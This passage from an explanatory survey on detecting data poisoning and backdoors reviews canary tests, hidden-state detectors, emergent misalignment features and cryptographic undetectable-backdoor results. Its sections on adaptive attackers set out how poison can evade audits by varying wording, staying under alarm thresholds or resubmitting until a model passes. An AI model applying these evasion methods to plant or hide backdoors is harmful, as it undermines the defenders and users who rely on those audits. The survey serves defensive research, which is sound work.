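$$\alpha\,A_{\text{main}}-(1-\alpha)\,A_{\text{sub}},$$

where $A_{\text{main}}$ is the accuracy on the main task, $A_{\text{sub}}$ is the success rate of the easy sub-task, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A defender willing to lose three points of accuracy to lower the attack success rate by 100 points would set $\alpha$ to $100/103$, or about 0.97.

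The abstract gives the improvement as three- to fivefold. The individual results vary slightly more:

| Task | Accuracy | Resistance point | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of clothing (FashionMNIST) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% | 3.4 times |
| Smiling faces (CelebA) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% | 3.9 times |
| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% | 5.3 times |
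| 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet) | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% | 2.5 times |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% | 3.9 times |

The new settings also helped against four CIFAR-10 backdoors that are more realistic than the easy sub-task, including one with a single-pixel trigger. All four needed more poison than the sub-task under the original settings, and the new settings raised the amount needed by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. This supports treating the amount needed for the sub-task as a minimum, though the researchers made this comparison only on CIFAR-10.

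Greater resistance lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by about 15 points when the resistance point increased ninefold, and by 42 points when it increased a hundredfold. The settings that prevent a model from learning a backdoor also make it harder for the model to learn rare but legitimate examples. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat photographs from the training data, the more resistant settings lowered accuracy on cats.

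Mithridates measures how readily a pipeline learns something the defender planted. It does not measure whether a canary test would detect the poisoning, because the researchers knew the trigger and tested it directly. It also cannot show whether a canary subset covers the right targets. The improvement on CIFAR-10 raised the number of poisoned images needed for the easy backdoor from three to 16, but a canary subset without the right target would miss the backdoor in both cases.

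The resistance point is also not a safe dose, because the backdoor already has half its full effect there and a smaller dose may work some of the time. The method doesn't give a minimum dose for attacks on single examples either, since the model only has to memorise one input and a single poisoned example may be enough.

Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of documents at every model size, which also casts doubt on expressing the minimum as a percentage. A defender who extrapolated from the percentage for the smallest model would expect an attack on the largest to need about 5,400 documents instead of 250. Defenders who run trials on a small dataset should therefore record the number of poisoned examples as well as their percentage.

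### The sensitivity floor

The sensitivity floor of a canary test is the smallest dose of poison that the test can detect. Below it, training on the poison may have changed the model without visibly changing its answers. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Its detector, the "Contamination Auditor via Neural Activation Representation Yield", is unrelated to canary subsets. Parekh fine-tuned small language models on medical advice, 1% to 20% of which was harmful, and compared what the models wrote with their hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally while processing text.

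The detector needs the base model, the fine-tuned model and 10 to 30 prompts on the relevant subject. It works as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the base model's hidden states. This is a second network that describes each state as a combination of a few features.
2. Run both models on every prompt and record the hidden state of a middle layer at the last token.
3. Subtract the base model's state from the fine-tuned model's, express the difference in terms of the features, and remove those associated with writing style.
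4. Square the length of what remains, average it over the prompts, and compare the result with the scores of clean fine-tuned models.

For a prompt $x$, the score is

$$S(x)=\bigl\lVert \text{Dec}\bigl(\text{mask}\bigl(\text{Enc}(h_{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_{\text{base}}(x))\bigr)\bigr)\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, Enc and Dec convert to and from features, and the mask removes the style features.

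In the main experiments, on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the hidden states separated contaminated from clean fine-tuning almost perfectly when only 1% of the examples were harmful. Harmful advice did not appear in the generated text until 7.5% of the examples were harmful, even though Parekh used a technique that exaggerates the differences between the fine-tuned model and its base. Training on harmless legal text or random tokens did not raise the score.

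The gap between 1% and 7.5% is uncertain because Parekh tested the text on only 30 prompts. At 7.5% contamination, four of the 30 answers were harmful (13.3%). If none of the 30 answers is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5% by the zero-failure bound. A larger canary subset might therefore have revealed harmful answers at a lower dose, but more prompts don't help if the model's answers have not changed at all.

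The evidence for the hidden-state test also has limits. The largest of the four models had 2 billion parameters. The abstract reports the near-perfect result at 1% for all four, but the comparison between models used higher doses and gave weaker results. In that comparison, SmolLM2 scored about 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Small LoRA updates reduced the main model's score to between 0.82 and 0.86. The separation was about as large at 1% contamination as at 20%, so the score is a poor measure of how much harmful data there was. This is hard to reconcile with Parekh's formula for the detection limit, which assumes that the shift grows in proportion to the contamination.

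Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in a much larger model. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples and tested it on 44 prompts, most of them unrelated to the training data. Malicious answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. An internal feature associated with toxic characters was already more active with 5% incorrect data, when the measured rate of malicious answers was still zero. Since most of the prompts covered other subjects, canaries about health or code might have failed earlier.

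### Reading internal states on canary prompts

A defender with access to a model's parameters can record its hidden states while running the canaries, then check both whether the answers are right and whether the model processes the prompts differently from the reference model. As with the activation scores of Haselhorst and colleagues, a difference only shows where to test further. When Parekh ranked prompts by the detector's score, 97% of the answers to the highest-ranked group were harmful, compared with 23% for the middle group. A defender could therefore sample many more answers for the canaries with the highest scores.

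It helps to know which internal features to look for. Wang and colleagues found the toxic-character feature by studying models they already knew were misbehaving. When they repeated the first step using only the fine-tuning data, without the prompts that reveal the misbehaviour, the feature still ranked among the 100 that had increased most, out of 2.1 million, but a person would still have had to recognise its importance. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that harmful fine-tuning also strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation in four open models. A list of such features could be a starting point, but it would not cover an attack that makes a model recommend one company's products.

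Next-token probabilities may provide some of the same information without access to hidden states. In one test, Parekh's detector identified harmful prompts no better than a simple comparison of the two models' output probabilities. Parekh does not report whether the probabilities would also reveal 1% contamination. Sun and colleagues got better results from output probabilities than from a direct comparison of hidden states when trying to find a poisoned task.

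Neither Parekh nor Wang and colleagues tested backdoors with a separate trigger. For those, the defender would probably still need prompts that contain the trigger or come close to it. A positive control can show how close the prompts have to be. The defender plants the same backdoor at several doses and records the lowest dose that changes the answers and the lowest that changes the hidden states.

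## Attackers who adapt to the canaries

The more an attacker knows about a canary test, the weaker a pass is as evidence that the model wasn't poisoned. An attacker who knows how the defender chooses canaries can target something they don't cover, and one who has the canaries can try to leave the model's behavior on them unchanged. But evasion usually makes an attack narrower or weaker, so a test that an informed attacker can evade may still limit the damage.

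### An attacker who knows nothing about the test

An attacker who doesn't know about the canaries has no reason to avoid them, so the detection formula applies unchanged. This attacker also can't check in advance whether a poisoned model would pass the canary tests.

Experiments by Suciu and colleagues show that a rehearsal can be misleading when the attacker has incomplete information. Their attacker prepared poison on its own copy of an Android malware detector, then used it on the real one. With full knowledge of the detector, the attack worked half the time. When the attacker knew only 20% of the features (the properties of an app that the detector examines), the attack succeeded 79% of the time on the copy but only 3% of the time on the real detector. With 60% of the features, the figures were 77% and 12%.

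Secrecy helped much less with an image classifier. Attackers who couldn't see the outer parts of the images succeeded 63% to 71% of the time, compared with 70% for a fully informed attacker. Hiding the network's design or its training images made little difference either. These experiments hid parts of the system rather than a set of canaries, so they are only indirect evidence for keeping canaries secret.

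### An attacker who knows how the defender chooses canaries

If the defender always tests the 100 most common tasks, an attacker who knows this can pick a task outside the list, and coverage falls to zero. Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a secret key. For a canary test, the key can be the outcome of a random draw, which the defender keeps secret while assuming that the attacker knows the method.

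Suppose there are 1,000 plausible tasks and the defender tests 100 of them at random. If an attack targets one task, the test has a 10% chance of including it. If an attack targets ten, the chance of including at least one is 65%. If the poison stays in the data and the defender redraws the 100 tasks at random for each monthly model, a single targeted task has a 72% chance of being tested within a year. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that the target is among the 1,000 tasks. The defender should give valuable targets a higher chance of selection.

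An attacker who knows that the defender tests the photographs easiest to poison has to target harder ones. For planes, Xu and colleagues found that attacks on the hardest photographs succeeded about half as often as attacks on the easiest.

Sun and colleagues tested two attackers who knew something about Localize-and-Detect, which raises an alarm if a new phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers for a task. The less informed attacker knew only that repetition helps the detector, and alternated between five ways of expressing the planted content. Of three models trained on this poison, two still produced some version of the content in at least 60% of their answers. One of those two passed the audit because its most frequent new phrase, "1997", had dropped from 92% of the answers to 42%.

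The other attacker knew that the detector counts recurring phrases the base model doesn't use. Sun and colleagues trained 12 models on poison worded to avoid such phrases. The attack success rate fell in all 12, by a median of 56 percentage points. Only two attacks still reached 60%, and the audit caught both, one by a margin of four answers out of 90.

The researchers acknowledge that this does not show the audit can resist an informed attacker. Ten of the 12 attacks were too weak to be a serious test, and four of those ten came from settings where the original attack had also fallen short of 60%. The researchers also designed the attacks before settling on the final detection rule. All the targets were names, which have few natural synonyms, so an attacker might find it easier to vary the wording of an opinion. The researchers suggest grouping answers by meaning instead of exact wording,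 but they did not test this.

### An attacker who has the canaries

An attacker with a copy of the canaries can try out poison on them and release only poison that passes. In the earlier example with a 5% initial probability of poisoning, a pass lowered the probability to 3.1%. If the attacker can avoid affecting any of the canaries, the poisoned model fails no more often than a clean one, and the probability stays at 5% whatever the result. A defender who doesn't know the canaries have leaked will still lower their estimate to 3.1% after a pass.

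It is harder to poison the target without affecting the canaries if they closely resemble it, especially in a filter like SpamBayes, which cannot memorise individual messages. In a large neural network, the amount of poison this takes probably depends on how similar the canaries are to the target.

The defender can respond to adaptive attackers by keeping the canaries secret, especially from anyone who supplies training data. This is difficult when another company runs the model, because that company receives every prompt the defender sends. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to trust the result. To address this, the defender can publish a hash of the canary file before the test and show the file to an independent auditor afterwards, so the auditor can confirm that nobody changed it.

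Keeping some canaries in reserve limits the damage if the others leak. The defender splits each group of canaries at random, uses one half for routine tests and saves the other half for important releases or suspected leaks. This weakens detection only slightly if the groups are large enough, since five independent canaries can reveal a covered attack almost as reliably as ten. However, the reserve has the same gaps in coverage as the canaries in use, so it doesn't protect against a leaked list of topics.

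### An attacker who sees the alarms

Suppose a client hires a contractor to fine-tune models. The client tests each model and returns those that fail. A dishonest contractor can keep submitting poisoned versions until one passes. If the test catches 90% of attacks and the client uses an independent set of canaries each time, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is $1-0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

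If the client reuses the same canaries, the contractor can also learn from the results. Each pass or failure gives at most one bit, enough to halve a list of possibilities, so six results could identify which of 64 topics the canaries cover. More detailed reports can reveal more to the contractor. The number of failures among 20 canaries can give up to 4.4 bits, and a separate result for each canary can give up to 20.

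Honest developers can also make a test less reliable by reusing it. Suppose a developer doesn't realise the data is poisoned and retrains with a new seed whenever the canaries fail. If each retrained model has a 30% chance of passing, there is an 83% chance that at least one of five will pass. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) describes the general problem, which is that classical statistics assumes an analysis fixed independently of the data. Once someone has used the result of a held-out test to decide what to try next, later results on the same test depend on the earlier ones.

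Rotation, or using new canaries for every test, avoids this dependence, but a hundred tests need a hundred sets of canaries. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) presents a method for which the amount of data needed grows with the square root of the number of questions. Ignoring other factors, a hundred questions would then need about ten times as much data as one. No efficient method can do much better for arbitrary statistical questions.

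The defender can also limit what each test reveals. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), analysts can access the held-out data only through an algorithm that limits what they learn. One version works because a long series of mostly uneventful results contains little information. For example, if the client runs up to 100 tests but replaces the canaries after the second alarm, there are only 5,051 possible sequences of results, or about 12 bits of information instead of 100.

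The paper uses an experiment on synthetic data to illustrate the danger of reuse and the benefit of controlled access. The experiment does not test defenses against poisoning, and the paper's guarantees concern random samples from a population, whereas defenders often choose canaries by hand. Still, the argument supports some simple precautions, such as reporting only "accepted" or "rejected" and limiting the number of submissions. An attacker who poisons public web pages gets much less feedback than a contractor, since months may pass between training runs and developers need not publish their canary results.

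### What evasion costs the attacker

An attack that affects fewer inputs is less likely to affect a canary, but it also reaches fewer real uses. Suppose the defender draws $n$ canaries at random from real requests, and an attack always works on a share $u$ of those requests. It misses every canary with probability $(1-u)^n$, so the share of requests it can expect to affect without detection is

$$u(1-u)^n.$$

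The table shows what this means for 300 canaries and a million requests, if any failure leads the defender to withdraw the model:

| Share of requests affected | Chance of missing every canary | Requests affected if undetected | Expected number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 10,000 | 490 |
| 0.33% | 37% | 3,300 | 1,220 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 | 740 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 100 | 97 |

The expected number is highest when $u = 1/(n+1)$, and doubling the number of canaries roughly halves that maximum. A canary test can therefore limit an attack that depends on ordinary users, even if the attacker knows exactly how large the test is.

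However, some attackers lose nothing by keeping their attack narrow. Someone who wants one malicious app approved needs only one success, and someone who can type a secret trigger doesn't need ordinary users to type it. Static tests initially missed Lamerton and Roger's narrow secret loyalty, for instance.

An attacker can also weaken the attack's effect to stay below an alarm threshold. The purchasing office raises the alarm if at least three more of its 20 Northgate canaries fail than before. If an attack gives the filter a 30% chance of misjudging each message, independently of the others, the alarm sounds about 96% of the time. At 10% it sounds 32% of the time, and at 5% only 8% of the time. To be fairly sure of avoiding the alarm, the competitor would have to let about 19 of every 20 bids through.

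Suciu and colleagues found a similar problem with thresholds when they tested target-aware RONI, which rejects training examples that do too much damage to a known target. Their attacker estimated the damage each poisoned example would do and could discard the most damaging ones. When the defender lowered the threshold, the defence caught more poison but also rejected more clean examples. The attacker could respond with still weaker examples, but would generally need more of them. Because the attacker had only a sample of the training data, it sometimes underestimated the damage, and the defence caught examples the attacker had expected to pass. Suciu and colleagues conclude that a good threshold is difficult to set by hand.

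Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that a poisoning attack must be both hard to detect and robust, meaning that it survives attempts to repair the model. They measured detectability as the probability that their detector gives a poisoned model a more suspicious score than a clean one, so 0.5 is chance. For a backdoor with a small patch as the trigger, more poison made the attack stronger and easier to detect:

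| Dataset | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

More poison also made the backdoor harder to remove. The researchers stopped each repair if accuracy fell by more than two percentage points. On CIFAR-10, trusted data equal to 1% of the training set was enough to bring the success rates of all six published attacks they tried down to 5% or less. On ImageNet, it took 2.5%. Repairs worked less well on CLIP, a larger model, where removing a backdoor completely could lower accuracy by up to eight points.

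None of the poisoning attacks was both robust and undetectable. The researchers tried to design one that was both by splitting the trigger into several parts. It kept a success rate of at least 35% after repair but was easy to detect. An attacker who could change the model's parameters directly did better, with a success rate of at least 75% after repair and a detectability of at most 0.66.

These figures do not apply directly to canaries, because the detector uses the model's parameters to search for triggers. They still suggest following a canary test with a repair on trusted data, since an attack that uses too little poison to be noticed may also be easier to remove. But an attack that is hard to detect can still succeed often. On CIFAR-10, five poisoned images gave a 69% success rate, and detection was barely better than chance.

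### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Defenders are in a much worse position when the attacker trains the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to build a classifier for loan applications. The company could plant a backdoor and sell customers a service that changes a few unimportant digits in an application so that the bank approves it.

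Their first result uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Roughly speaking, the backdoored classifier gives the answer the attacker wants whenever the input contains a valid signature. An attacker can add such a backdoor to any classifier. If nobody can forge the signatures, no efficient algorithm that can only run the original and backdoored models can find an input on which they differ. More canaries or a perfect reference model would not help, because coverage is practically zero. Even a defender who has seen some triggered inputs can't produce a new one.

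A defender who can read the model's parameters might notice the signature check. The second result rules out detection even then, but only for particular training methods. One is random Fourier features, which transforms the data with randomly chosen functions before fitting a simple classifier. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the "random" numbers. If certain mathematical problems about lattices are hard to solve, as the proof assumes, no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from a clean one, even with the parameters, the training data and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result, under a different assumption, for simple neural networks with one hidden layer. They do not prove one for large language models.

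The bank's best defense is to control the training. It could supply the random numbers itself and require a proof that the company ran the agreed computation. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training alone, and the proof doesn't solve the problem if the company also designs the training method. A little further training may not help either, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

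Someone who only contributes poisoned data controls neither the parameters nor the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted through poisoning alone would probably be detectable, but they do not prove it.

### Defence against a randomly chosen trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job. Instead of judging a whole model, the defender receives one input and decides whether it triggers a backdoor. The attacker may change the model in any way but has to make the backdoor work for a random trigger. They describe this as a game:

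1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean classifier $f$ from some class of classifiers.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger, $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

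The defender can examine the classifier fully and see its answers on random inputs. With unlimited computing time, the highest probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defence therefore works well if the backdoor affects a share of inputs much smaller than 1/VC.

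To win, the defender learns from a small random sample of the classifier's answers, predicts its answer for the suspicious input and compares the prediction with the actual answer. Suppose the VC dimension is 100 and the sample contains 1,000 inputs. The best-known learning guarantee then limits the average error to about 10%. If the backdoor affects one input in 100,000, the sample has about a 1% chance of including an affected input. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote, so that one contaminated sample doesn't decide the result.

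The guarantee depends on the trigger being drawn at random. If the attacker could choose it, the clean and backdoored classifiers could be mirror images of each other, and the defender couldn't tell which was which. An attacker who sells loan approvals to any customer has to make the backdoor work for inputs that other people choose. An attacker with one victim in mind doesn't have to do this, so the guarantee may not apply.

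Computing time also limits the defence. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, none exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which is broad enough to include large neural networks. Even where the defence works, it checks inputs while the model is in use, so it could supplement a canary test, but the defender could not use it to decide whether to release the model.

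### Why ordinary poisoning is easier to reconstruct

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned examples cannot get the same cryptographic protection. Such an attacker relies on training to teach the model the rule for which inputs are triggers. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training and learn the rule equally well. Any rule too hard for the defender to learn this way is therefore also too hard for the poisoned model.

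Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on the number at a single secret position. The poisoned models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Both sets of models stayed at about 50%, which is chance, even though the poisoned models had memorised most of their training examples.

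The proof does not cover poison whose content the attacker optimised using a secret key. It also assumes that the defender has representative examples of the trigger, which is the coverage problem again. In another experiment, the backdoor required every string in a set to be present. The defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.
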